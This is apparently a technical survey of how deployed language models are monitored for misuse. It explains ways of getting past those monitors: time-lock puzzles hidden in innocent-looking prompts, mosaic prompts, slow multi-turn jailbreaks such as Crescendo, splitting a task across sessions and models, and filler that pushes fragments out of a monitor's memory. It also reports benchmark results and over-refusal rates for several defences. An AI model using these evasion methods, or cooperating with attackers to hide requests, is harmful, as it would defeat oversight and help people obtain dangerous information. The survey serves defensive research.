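A monitor that reads the input undermines the assumption about the key, because the input usually contains the instructions for the code. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their all-or-nothing result doesn't cover monitors that read both sides of an exchange, but they point out two remaining difficulties. The instructions may be a complicated program, and running it may be the only sure way to find out what it does. The user and the model could also agree on a key in full view of the monitor, using the same mathematics that lets two strangers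 set up an encrypted connection. Each side picks a secret number and sends only a value computed from it. But the model has to keep its number somewhere, and a provider that records the model's reasoning and tool calls would probably find it.

### Combining permitted answers

Even a monitor that could read every code would be open to decomposition attacks, which Glukhov and colleagues call mosaic prompts. They write a harmful text $w$ as

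$$w = S(e_1, \dots, e_n),$$

where each $e_i$ is a harmless answer and $S$ is the way the answers fit together. The monitor can check every $e_i$ it sees, but $S$ may exist only in the user's head. *LLM Censorship* describes a user who collects the pieces in separate sessions. The later version, *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), adds separate accounts and other companies' models. A provider with perfect records of its own traffic would still lack any answers that came from a competitor.

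The strictest defence they consider lets the model send only replies that people have approved in advance. This works well against codes, because an encrypted answer would almost never match an approved reply. To rule out mosaics as well, someone would have to check combinations of replies. With 1,000 approved replies, there are about $1.9 \times 10^{17}$ ways to choose seven.

Even if a model may answer only yes or no, a user can in principle extract forbidden text by asking about one binary digit at a time. "Dana reports to Omar" has 20 characters, or 160 binary digits at the usual eight per character, so extracting it would take 160 answers. The model would have to settle on the same sentence in every session, and a monitor that reads inputs would have a good chance of noticing such odd questions, although a question about who looks after invoices would seem ordinary.

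Unlike the result about codes, this argument doesn't show that an attacker gains anything, since the user may already need to know most of $w$ to ask for the right pieces. A guarantee would therefore have to limit what a user can learn from all the answers together. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) defines such a limit for forbidden information and designs a defence that meets it by randomising responses. Meeting the limit makes responses less useful, and the paper works out this trade-off.

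### Hiding a request behind a long computation

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on monitors that read the input. The attack needs no secret shared between the user and the model, but it relies on the monitor having less time to compute than the model.

The tool is a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make and slow to solve. The maker multiplies two large primes $p$ and $q$ to get $N$, picks a number $r$, and locks a message with

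$$s = r^{2^t} \bmod N,$$

the remainder when $r^{2^t}$ is divided by $N$. Anyone who has only $N$ and $r$ must square $r$ and take the remainder, $t$ times in a row. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help. The maker knows $p$ and $q$ and can first replace the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$.

With $p = 7$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, a solver squares ten times and gets 16. The maker divides $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ by $6 \times 10 = 60$, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates $2^4 = 16$ directly. If $t$ were a billion, the solver would need a billion squarings, while the maker's work would hardly grow.

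A locked message looks like a string of random digits, which a monitor could block, so Ball and colleagues hide it in ordinary text. A language model uses random numbers to pick each word according to the probabilities it has calculated. The attacker has a model write an innocent prompt, using the locked message in place of the random numbers. To anyone who can't open the lock, the result looks like any other prompt. For the proof, Ball and colleagues construct a target model that recovers the digits from the words, opens the lock and answers the hidden request. On nearly all ordinary prompts, it behaves just like the model it was made from.

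The theorem holds for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. If $t$ is the computing time the model can spend on each token, no prompt filter whose running time grows more slowly than $t^{\varepsilon}$, for some fixed $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, can reliably tell the attacker's prompts from innocent ones.

This covers only monitors that read prompts. The constructed model gives its harmful answer in plain text, so a monitor that reads replies could still catch it. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem for output filters, which holds even if the filter reads both the prompt and the reply and has more computing power than the model. There, the model locks a harmful message inside an ordinary-looking reply, and unlocking it takes more time than the filter has.

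The output theorem depends on a measure of harm that represents the reply's effects in the world, which neither the filter nor the model can consult. The proof defines this measure so that a reply counts as harmful if it contains a locked message that is harmful when opened. In the formal version, opening the lock takes longer than any real user could wait. Ball and colleagues note that a lock that opens faster also works, but only against filters with correspondingly less time. In practice, the risk comes from a user who is willing to compute for longer than the monitor does.

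The paper also proves stronger versions for a model that cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, or if the model has a public encryption key, even a filter with far more computing power than the model can't detect the hidden requests. A filter that rewrites prompts might destroy the hidden digits, so the theorem for such filters covers only edits that a watermark (a hidden mark in the text) could survive.

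All the time-lock results assume that nobody can find a shortcut through the squarings. Cryptographers have studied the puzzle since 1996, but this assumption remains unproven. Anyone who can factor $N$ has the shortcut, and a large quantum computer could factor it. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the US post-quantum standards. Other time-lock puzzles use mathematics that quantum computers are not known to break, but Ball and colleagues left open whether their proof applies to those puzzles. Unusually, breaking the original puzzle would help the defender.

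### From the theorems to a deployed monitor

Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by Gluch, stress that the time-lock theorem supplies a new malicious model for each honest one. It doesn't show that an attacker can get past the filter on a model that someone has already trained honestly and deployed. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes beyond the formal statement by presenting the result as applying to every filter-based system, now and in future.

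Ball, Gluch and colleagues defend this approach in the conference version of their paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026). They argue that an outside body that can't inspect a model's internals needs a filter that works for every possible model, so a single counterexample is enough. This is a good argument against a regulator relying on filters around a model it can't inspect. It is weaker for a company that trained the model itself, unless someone has tampered with the training.

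They also argue that real models already behave somewhat like the constructed one, since many will decode a message and then follow it. In their small tests, encoding raised the share of jailbreak prompts that got past Llama Guard, a small open monitor, from 34% to between 66% and 88%, depending on the code. But in these attacks the attacker has to tell the model to decode something, and that instruction is visible in the prompt, so the theorem's guarantee that the prompt looks innocent doesn't apply.

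The 2025 version responds to the objection that the constructed model is contrived by citing a 2016 theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts (programs that hold and move digital money). The thief used a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. The example is fair, but it shows only that contrived flaws sometimes matter.

The size of the gap between filter and model also matters. If $\varepsilon$ were one half, the theorem would rule out filters with fewer than about a million steps for a model with a trillion. A monitor with a tenth of the model's computing time falls outside the theorem, because $t/10$ grows faster than $t^{\varepsilon}$. The proof gives no reason to think such a monitor must fail, but it doesn't show that the monitor is safe. The relevant gap is in sequential steps, and it may be wider than model sizes suggest. A classifier can read a prompt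 in one pass through its layers, while a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning goes through its layers 10,000 times.

A provider could close the gap by using a monitor as powerful as the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald give three reasons why their theorem assumes a weaker one. First, if the equally powerful monitor were trustworthy, the provider could use it in place of the model. Second, if it weren't, the provider would have to align it too. Third, the proof doesn't cover such a monitor. Inputs designed to fool it might still work, but finding out would require looking at the model's internals. Computing overhead is another obstacle, since it would be far higher than the roughly 1% Anthropic achieved with its latest system.

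Glukhov and colleagues describe their results as worst cases. They accept that attackers may never find the programs that defeat a checker, and that machine-learning detectors can make attacks harder. But they think attackers could reliably use recoding and mosaics.

Making attacks harder can help a lot. The protection depends mostly on how hard it is to find the first universal jailbreak, because one that has worked once will probably work again. Attempts are therefore not independent. If they were, the drop in attack success from 86% to 4.4% that Anthropic measured for its first classifiers would raise the number of attempts needed to get 24 answers from about 28 to about 545. More than 500 of those would fail, and the provider could notice the failures and close the account.

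The proofs also suggest that a provider might put effort into a second monitor that reviews suspicious traffic later. A time lock only has to outlast the monitor, and a monitor that must answer before the user sees a reply has very little time. The second monitor can take hours, so to outlast it, a locked prompt would have to keep the model itself computing for hours, which would be expensive and easy to spot. Both groups leave out monitors that read a model's activations, such as Anthropic's probe, which might detect a hidden request once the model has decoded it.

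Giving a monitor more time or access to activations helps little against mosaics, because a monitor that reads only one session still doesn't have the questions the user asked elsewhere.

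## Requests that build up over one conversation

When a user asks for all the pieces in one conversation, a monitor with the conversation view can at least read them. Suppose the person who wants the organisation chart starts by asking how companies like this one usually organise their finance work. The assistant answers in general terms. The person then asks which of those teams exist at this company, whom a supplier should contact in each, and whether those contacts share a manager. Each question asks for only a little more than the assistant has already said. Because the model's input on each call includes its earlier replies, each answer also makes the next one look like a continuation rather than a new disclosure.

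In Crescendo, a 2024 attack, the user sends a series of innocuous requests and reaches the harmful content only after building up enough shared context (*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, 2026). ActorAttack, also from 2024, splits a forbidden goal into harmless-looking questions about a network of people and things connected to it (Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues, *Cognitive Firewall*, 2026).

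Some attacks that seem to work through gradual drift may succeed just because the attacker keeps trying. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) cites earlier work by Yang and colleagues, who found that multi-turn jailbreaks do about as well as repeatedly trying a single-turn attack. If so, a monitor should look for users who keep returning to the same request as well as for requests that gradually escalate.

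### Why combining scores is hard

The simplest way to monitor a conversation is to score each turn from 0 to 1 and combine the scores. For example, a monitor might score three ten-turn conversations: one with a single alarming turn, one slow attack, and one harmless discussion of drug doses and side effects.

| Conversation | Scores | Mean | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarming turn | One at 0.9, nine at 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
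| Slow attack | Ten at 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Medical discussion | Ten at 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 |

The mean ranks the conversation with the alarming turn as the safest of the three, because the nine quiet turns dilute that turn's high score. The maximum detects the alarming turn but gives the slow attack the same score as a single mildly sensitive question. The sum detects the slow attack but grows with length, so a harmless conversation of 30 turns at 0.1 also reaches 3.0. No formula applied to these scores can separate the slow attack from the medical discussion, because both have the same ten numbers.

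Weighting later turns more heavily doesn't rescue the mean. Corll points out that for any positive weights $w_i$ and scores $s_i$,

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i} \le \max_i s_i .$$

If the monitor flags at 0.7, an attacker who keeps every turn at 0.3 can continue forever. Corll's alternative starts from the highest score and adds to it:

$$\text{score} = \max_i s_i + 0.45\,\frac{n_+}{n} + \text{bonuses},$$

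where $n_+$ of the $n$ turns have a score above zero. The bonuses cover several kinds of suspicious phrase, rising scores and near-identical requests. Without any bonus, the slow attack gets 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75, which is enough for a flag. So does the medical discussion.

On 10,654 conversations, this formula had a recall of 90.8% and a false-positive rate of 1.2%. But Corll had assembled nearly all the attacks from known jailbreak phrases, and the scores came from a list of patterns that match such phrases. The result also depends heavily on the factor that the formula sets to 0.45. In the tuning runs, raising this factor from 0.375 to 0.400 lifted recall from 77.4% to 89.8%, because many attacks scored exactly 0.3 on every turn and crossed the threshold together. On Crescendo-style conversations, recall was zero. Those attackers used no suspicious phrases, so every turn scored zero and no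 formula for combining the scores could have detected the attacks.

Taking the maximum score works better if one of the scores covers the whole conversation. Guida and colleagues use a small language model to run four separate checks: what the request would achieve, whether the user claims special authority, whether the conversation is escalating, and whether the reply is harmful. Any one alarm blocks the turn, even if the other three checks find nothing. The escalation check was the first to fire in 48 of the 50 Crescendo conversations. On 50 jailbreaks written by people, attack success fell from 74% to 14%. The system refused 8% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but these were single prompts, so the test doesn't show how often the escalation check misfires in a long harmless conversation.

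### What to keep besides a score

Five systems from 2026 store more than a number for each turn: *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues), *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues), *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues), *PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar), and TurnGate, from *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues).

| System | What it uses | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE | The conversation, signs of manipulation in it, and a harmless and a hostile reading | Answer, answer in general terms, or decline |
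| THRD | The current request's risk, plus verdicts on the history and the last reply | Answer, answer with care, or refuse from then on |
| SpecGuard | A list of observed facts for each turn | Whether a forbidden pattern has occurred |
| PsychoPass | The path that the messages trace through a space of meanings | Whether an attack will succeed |
| TurnGate | The conversation and the next reply, before the user sees it | Deliver or block the reply |

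### Weighing two readings

In TRACE, the guarded model does the judging itself, so TRACE is not a monitor in the strict sense. Before each reply, the model writes an assessment that the user doesn't see. It first looks for eleven signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation, splitting a task, or claiming authority to unlock an answer. It then makes the best case that the user means no harm and the best case that they mean harm, and rates how plausible each is from 1 to 10.

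The model uses the two ratings to give the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5. It answers in full at 1 or 2, gives only general information at 3, and declines at 4 or 5. The ratings are independent, so a harmless and a hostile reading of the same conversation can both be moderately plausible. A patient's questions about drug doses might get a high harmless rating and a low hostile one, even if every question sounds as sensitive as an attacker's.

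To train TRACE, Miah and colleagues ran five automated attacks against three open models and collected 4,000 conversations. They added 3,000 harmless conversations, 2,400 on everyday topics and 600 on sensitive ones. They cut each conversation at every user message, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the assessment the model should have made at that point. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, first learned to imitate about 12,500 of these examples.

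The model was then trained on another 5,700 examples by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The training penalised rating a conversation one level too safe twice as heavily as rating it one level too dangerous. When the right action was to answer in full, it penalised a refusal as heavily as a harmful reply. This stage cut average attack success from 29.0% to 14.5% and slightly reduced needless refusals.

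The test used seven automated attacks and 120 harmful goals kept out of training. The strongest of the six other defences was STAIR, a model trained to reason about the safety of a prompt before answering. The table gives the percentage of goals the attacker achieved.

| Attack | In TRACE's training? | No defence | STAIR | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | Yes | 90.8 | 44.2 | 20.8 |
| Crescendo | Yes | 74.2 | 10.0 | 14.2 |
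| ActorAttack | Yes | 45.0 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Chain-of-Attacks | Yes | 98.3 | 42.5 | 21.7 |
| ICON | Yes | 86.7 | 69.2 | 1.7 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | No | 80.8 | 24.2 | 20.0 |
| AMA | No | 48.3 | 20.0 | 19.2 |
| Average | | 74.9 | 31.4 | 14.5 |

The overall average overstates TRACE's advantage over STAIR on new attacks. On the five attacks that supplied TRACE's training data, TRACE averages 12.5% and STAIR 35.2%, and ICON alone accounts for more than half of the overall gap between them. On the two new attacks, TRACE averages 19.6% and STAIR 22.1%. On AMA, they differ by one goal out of 120.

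TRACE gets this protection against new attacks with far fewer refusals than STAIR. Miah and colleagues tested it on two sets of harmless prompts about sensitive subjects. It fully answered 93.0% of the 2,077 prompts in PHTest and 93.6% of the 250 in XSTest, an average of 93.3%. The undefended model averaged 93.0%, so the training added no measurable refusals. STAIR fully answered only 53.1%, so an operator using it could expect to leave almost half of legitimate questions on sensitive subjects without a full answer.

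But these prompts all stand alone, so they don't show how often TRACE would refuse at the eighth turn of a real discussion about medication, after seven turns that might each look like part of a pattern. The assessments also use an average of 251 extra tokens per turn in harmless conversations and 521 under attack.

The training recipe worked about equally well on a second small model, Qwen3 8B, where average attack success fell from 77.0% to 13.8%. A newer system, *ShallowDefend* (2026), also assesses the user's intent first, then commits to a decision, then replies.

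### Formulas and explicit rules

THRD needs no training. It asks a language model to rate the risk $R$ of the current request from 1 to 5, to judge whether the history looks malicious, and to judge whether the model's last reply could help someone do harm. It combines them as

$$F = R + \left(1 - \frac{R-1}{4}\right)H,$$

where $H$ is zero if the history and the last reply both looked safe on the previous turn, and positive otherwise. History counts in full when the current request looks harmless, counts half at $R = 3$, and drops out at $R = 5$, where the request is alarming enough by itself. The system adds a penalty if $F$ hasn't fallen over three turns. Above 2 the model answers with care, and above 3.5 it refuses.

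The current requests in the slow attack and the medical discussion look alike, so the formula can separate the two only if the verdict on the history does. Ma and colleagues tested how much each part matters, using an attack called X-Teaming on Llama 3 8B. The full system let 1.6% of attacks through, compared with 26.1% without the verdict on the history and 17.1% without the verdict on replies. The order of the turns mattered much less: shuffling the history before the model judged it raised the success rate of another attack, Tempest, from 0.7% to 1.3% on one model and from 0.8% to 1.2% on the other.

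Between 0.2% and 4.0% of attacks succeeded across two models, two attack methods and two sets of harmful requests. On XSTest, the THRD defence refused 12.4% of harmless prompts with Qwen2.5 7B and 18.8% with Llama 3 8B, both 2.8 percentage points higher than without it. Ma and colleagues trace most of these mistakes to single words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process.

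A false refusal does more harm in a conversation than in a single exchange, because THRD refuses everything after its first refusal. If each turn on a sensitive topic had an independent 2.8% chance of a false refusal, about a quarter of harmless ten-turn conversations would be cut off. The rule does help stop attackers from rephrasing and trying again, and without it their success rate rose from 1.6% to 5.2%. The checks are also slow, taking about 15 to 22 seconds per turn on a single graphics card.

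Guida and colleagues built their own version of THRD, which let through 20% of ActorAttack conversations and 40% of human-written jailbreaks. This isn't a fair test of the original, because their version left out the verdict on replies and they chose its settings by hand. Still, the results suggest that the very low figures may not hold for other attacks.

SpecGuard replaces the language model's judgment with rules that a person can read. A set of text patterns turns each turn into some of fifteen facts, such as "the user states a harmful aim" or "the reply gives procedural detail". Ten rules then say which combinations are forbidden, within one turn or across two neighbouring turns. One of them is, in simplified form,

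$$\mathbf{F}\big(\text{harmful aim} \wedge \mathbf{X}(\text{request to continue} \wedge \text{detailed help})\big).$$

$\mathbf{F}$ means "at some turn" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next turn". The rule matches if the user states a harmful aim, asks the model in the next turn to continue, and gets detailed help instead of a refusal. Some of the fifteen facts record that an earlier turn set up a harmful aim, which lets the rules cover longer gaps. Every flag lists the rule and the turns that triggered it, so a reviewer can check it quickly. The whole process takes about 14 milliseconds per turn on an ordinary processor.

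| Test set | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | 2.8% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | 10.7% |
| SafeMTData (ActorAttack) | 90.7% | 3.6% |

SpecGuard did far better than four guard models, but Li and colleagues ran those models on each turn separately, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of SpecGuard's method from the benefit of seeing more of the conversation. Their comparison of SpecGuard's rules with each other gives a clearer measure of what looking across turns adds. On SafeMTData, adding the six rules that cover two turns to the four that cover one caught 184 more attacks and caused only five more false alarms. On the English set, it caught 172 more attacks and caused 14 more false alarms.

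Rules like the one above only work if the user reveals a harmful aim in words that match the patterns. The person trying to get the organisation chart never mentions a chart. The assistant is allowed to answer each of their questions, so neither the request nor the reply would necessarily produce a damning fact.

### The shape of a conversation

PsychoPass analyzes how a conversation moves rather than what its messages say about harm. It turns each message into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, so the conversation forms a path. It then measures features such as the path's length, how direct it is, and whether it doubles back.

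Ozmen and Majumdar generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks and trained simple classifiers to tell the successful ones from the failures. The classifiers reached an AUC of 0.991, but they had mostly learned to measure the length of the conversation rather than the shape of its path. Failed attacks ran to the limit of eight turns, while successful ones stopped after 3.3 turns on average. Removing the number of turns from the data did not change the result, because the classifiers could still infer it from the length of the path.

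When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Recall was 66% to 69%, and precision was about 30%. About 22% of these attacks succeeded, so the classifiers must also have flagged 40% to 46% of the failed ones. Every conversation in the test was an attack, so the results don't show how often the classifiers would flag harmless conversations.

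The experiment is mainly useful as a warning about other tests. If the attacks in a test set differ in length from the harmless conversations, a monitor can score well by counting turns. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results both with and without matching the conversations for length.

### The turn that completes the harm

A monitor that has to step in during a conversation must also choose when. Shen and colleagues define the right moment as the first turn at which the user would have enough information to carry out the harmful goal $g$:

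$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\}.$$

Here $x_t$ contains the conversation so far, the new question and the model's draft reply, and Suff is 1 if all of that together is enough. A harmless conversation never reaches $t^*$. The draft matters here, as it does for an exchange classifier, because a detailed answer to a worrying question could complete the attack, while a general one may reveal nothing useful.

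TurnGate is a four-billion-parameter monitor that reads each draft and either blocks or delivers it. Shen and colleagues trained it on conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity, drawn from a set of 8,000 attacks and 8,000 harmless conversations that share much of their technical vocabulary. An automated judge had marked $t^*$ in each attack.

In the test, TurnGate blocked 41.4% of attacks at the right turn and 40.9% too early, and it missed 17.7%. It also cut off 16.6% of harmless conversations. That rate would be intolerable for ordinary traffic, but these conversations were deliberately difficult, much like the medical discussion. Blocking early does no harm when the user is an attacker, but it shows that TurnGate often acts before the evidence is complete, when innocent users are hardest to tell from attackers.

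Much of TurnGate's benefit came from its training rather than from seeing the whole conversation. When Shen and colleagues simply prompted GPT-5.2 to judge the same conversations, it let through 82.6% of the harmless ones, almost the same share as TurnGate, but missed 78.7% of attacks. Llama Guard, which also received the whole conversation, missed 99.8% of attacks. Providers may therefore gain very little from giving an existing guard model longer histories.

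The monitor also misses more attacks on subjects it wasn't trained on. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for a version trained on cybersecurity.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most of the automated attacks in these tests adapt to the model's replies by rephrasing after a refusal or trying another route. An attacker who knows how the defence works could do more, and none of the five systems has been fully tested against such an attacker.

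Miah and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew the format of TRACE's hidden assessment could try to manipulate it, or write requests that avoid the eleven signs. Ma and colleagues leave open how well THRD would work against attacks designed around its prompts and scoring. They also expect more trouble from attackers who spread their intent over much longer conversations. In their tests, THRD's first refusal came within three turns in nearly all attacks, so the slow attack with ten turns at 0.3 is largely untested.

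Li and colleagues tested SpecGuard only on recorded conversations, and they accept that publishing the rules could help people evade them. An attacker could probably evade a rule about neighbouring turns by inserting a harmless question between them, unless one of the facts about earlier turns still applied. For PsychoPass, Ozmen and Majumdar generated the attacks first and classified them afterwards, so nothing in the setup pushed the attacking model to disguise its path.

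Guida and colleagues wrote 20 attacks with full knowledge of their four checks, aiming five at each. The system stopped 18, and the other two split up the task. They describe this as a qualitative check, and 20 examples written by the system's own designers can't establish much more.

In TurnGate's live test, the most demanding one, an automated attacker talked to the guarded model, detected when a reply was blocked, and backed up to try another route. It succeeded on 26% of its goals in one round of five attempts, and on just under 68% after five rounds. The attacker had no information about how TurnGate made its decisions, and it used the same method that had produced the training data, which should have favoured the defence. An attacker with inside knowledge or a new method might need fewer attempts.

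A blocked attacker also keeps every answer the model gave before the block. They can open a new conversation and ask only for the missing piece, and a monitor that checks each conversation separately will assess that request without the earlier ones.

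## Tasks split across separate sessions: what to remember about an account

Someone who collects the organisation chart over several conversations has to put the pieces together themselves, which takes only patience. Combining the pieces of a harder task may take skill the attacker lacks, but a second language model can supply some of it.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) paired a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weak one that usually accepts them but does difficult work badly. The strong model does the difficult, harmless part of a task, and the weak model does the easy, harmful part. In one test, the goal was a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The strong model wrote a secure program, and the weak model edited it to add the flaw.

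Across 300 such tasks, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, with GPT-4 judging the results. Opus never succeeded alone. Llama alone succeeded on 2% of the tasks in one step and 3% in two, so splitting the work barely helped without the strong model. Adding Opus raised Mistral 7B's success rate from 24% to 50%, but Mixtral 8x7B's only from 25% to 31%.

Opus contributed only ordinary, secure code to these attacks. A monitor that read its replies would have had nothing to flag.

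### What the strong model adds

The help that an attacker gets from the strong model, beyond what the weak one could do alone, is called uplift. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define it for a set of harmful tasks $T$ as

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T),$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of tasks that the attacker completes with the strong model's help and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share that the weak model completes when asked directly.

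Most older test sets can't measure uplift. On the chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks in one popular set, HarmBench, most models scored above 80% with a simple jailbreak, so a stronger model could add little. Another set, WMDP, has multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to weapons and hacking. Two Claude models with strong safety training answered more than 99.9% of these, so an attacker would have almost no refusals to get around.

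Brown and colleagues therefore built a new set, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more harmful ones, then kept a question only if it passed three filters:

- Several strong models that were willing to answer all chose the same option.
- Claude models with safety training refused the question.
- Weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs.

The main text starts from 4,800 candidate questions, of which 4,042 passed the first filter, 1,227 passed the second, and 50, all on biology, passed the third. An appendix instead describes 7,500 candidates over three rounds. By either count, about 1% or fewer survived. There are also 15 questions on cybersecurity. The official answers are based on agreement between models and were not checked, so some could be wrong.

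The attacker in the main test was Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. It split each biology question into smaller ones, asked the strong model each one separately, and used the replies to choose an answer option. In a second version, Brown and colleagues first trained Qwen to split questions better. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Split | Split, after training |
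|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

Splitting the questions worked far better than any jailbreak on GPT-5. Gemini answered most of the questions when asked directly, so an attacker had little reason to split them, and jailbreaks worked better than splitting.

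The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% makes the uplift look much larger than it is. Guessing among four options would score 25% on average, and GPT-5 scored lower only because refusals count as wrong answers. Qwen scored between 28% and 33% when it did everything itself, including answering the smaller questions, so GPT-5 added roughly 17 to 23 percentage points. With only 50 questions, a different sample could easily move the 50.6% by seven points in either direction.

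GPT-5 also answered only 48.3% of the smaller questions. Many of them evidently still looked harmful, so an attacker who split the original questions more skilfully might gain more.

Uplift shrinks as the attacker's own model improves. Qwen2.5 72B, a larger open model, scored 68% alone and 78% with GPT-5's help. Qwen3 235B scored 73% with or without help. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 34% to 71%, but its low starting score partly reflects refusals, which an attacker could remove with further training. Brown and colleagues point out that a provider's faster hardware or better tools may help even an attacker who has an equally good model.

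Splitting a question doesn't improve answers in general. On the original WMDP questions, which strong models don't refuse, it did worse than asking directly. The gain on the refused questions therefore came from obtaining knowledge that the strong model would have refused to give if asked directly.

Better models may also give more useful answers to the separate questions. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one open model to split each of 600 harmful goals into five questions and combine the answers, and varied only the model that answered. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, a panel of four language models more often chose the results built from larger models' answers as more helpful towards the goal.

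Partial refusals were a weak defence in this test. They can still contain the fragment the attacker needs. GPT-5.2 refused only 1.8% of the questions outright and partially refused another 19.2%, yet its results stayed competitive with the other models'. DeepSeek's model refused 11.1% outright, and its results were comparatively poor.

Liao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the risk. Let $R$ be the chance that the combined answers are harmful, and $R^*$ the same chance for a model that reproduced the answers in its training data perfectly. If the attacker asks $k$ questions and the model's average error in predicting a whole answer is $\varepsilon$, then

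$$R \ge R^* - \sqrt{k\varepsilon/2}.$$

As the model improves, $\varepsilon$ falls and the bound rises towards $R^*$. But with five questions, the square root reaches 1 at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, and the bound is then uninformative. Since $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the errors over all the words in an answer, it could easily exceed 0.4 for a long answer. The theorem gives a reason why better models could increase the risk, but it is too loose to estimate by how much.

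### What a new session changes

None of these results separates the effect of splitting a task from the effect of spreading it over sessions, but Isak and Dressman measured the two separately. They had experts split two harmful projects, a phishing kit and an improvised incendiary weapon, into pieces. They then gave the same pieces to nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in three ways: all in one message, one per turn in a single conversation, or one per session. In the last case, a new session received earlier results only if its piece required them.

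The test ran each combination 20 times, for a total of 1,080 runs, or 360 for each way of delivering the pieces. The average attack success rate was 18.7% in one message, 26% over several turns and 37.4% over several sessions. The last two used the same pieces, so the difference of about 11 percentage points measures how much an attacker gains by hiding each piece from the sessions that handle the others. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures when the pieces went to separate sessions.

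An attempt counted as a success if the combined result met at least half the items on a checklist, so some "successful" kits still lacked important parts. Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.6 Sol met no checklist items for the incendiary weapon. Splitting the task made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, but this doesn't mean they refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro met several items on the phishing checklist in nearly half its runs, more often than any other model except GPT-5 mini.

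Each run used only one model. Isak and Dressman expect that an attacker would do better by sending each piece to the model most likely to comply.

### Four kinds of memory

To catch someone who splits a task across sessions, a provider needs a stateful monitor, which uses information from earlier messages or sessions to assess later ones. A busy account may have thousands of messages, so the designer has to decide what the monitor keeps.

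| Memory | What the monitor keeps | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling window | The latest prompts | Harmless filler between the pieces |
| Suspicion buffer | The prompts with the highest harm scores | Pieces that look no worse than the filler |
| Bounded set of fragments | The highest-ranked messages from all sessions | Rewording, or repeated messages that take up the space |
| Inventory | Which items on an expert's list the account has obtained | An attack that is missing from the list |

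The simplest approach is to keep a rolling window of the account's most recent prompts. Brown and colleagues assume that a monitor can read about 30 prompts of 1,000 tokens each. This works if every second prompt belongs to the attack. But if the attacker puts 29 harmless prompts between one piece and the next, the window never contains two pieces. The person who wants the organisation chart could do this with a few weeks of ordinary customer questions.

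### Keeping the most suspicious prompts

The suspicion buffer also holds 30 prompts, but it keeps the ones from the account's whole history that a small monitor scored as most suspicious. A second language model, the judge, then reads them together, starting with the most suspicious, and decides whether the user is harmful. Filler prompts can push out a piece of a split task only if they score higher.

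The small monitor therefore needs some ability to tell pieces from filler. Brown and colleagues tested Llama Guard on pieces of their refused questions and, as harmless examples, pieces of WMDP questions that models answer. Its AUC was 0.60, not much better than guessing. Training it on examples of the same attack raised the AUC to 0.76. On jailbreaks, which are easier to recognise, the same training raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.89.

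A weak score can still be good enough to sort prompts for a better judge. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 on single prompts to 0.86 on buffers, but with the trained Llama Guard it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Most of the benefit therefore depended on the judge's ability to relate the prompts to one another. Even with Llama 3 70B, a random harmless user would score as more suspicious than a random attacker about one time in seven.

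The evidence that the buffer resists filler is less convincing. Brown and colleagues diluted the harmful prompts from one in ten to one in 4,000. At 90% recall, the buffer's precision stayed between 13% and 19%, while the precision of a monitor that judged single prompts fell from 16% to almost zero. But the simulated users had sent at most 400 prompts each. If that limit also applied in this test, fewer than one in ten attackers in the most diluted case would have sent any harmful prompt.

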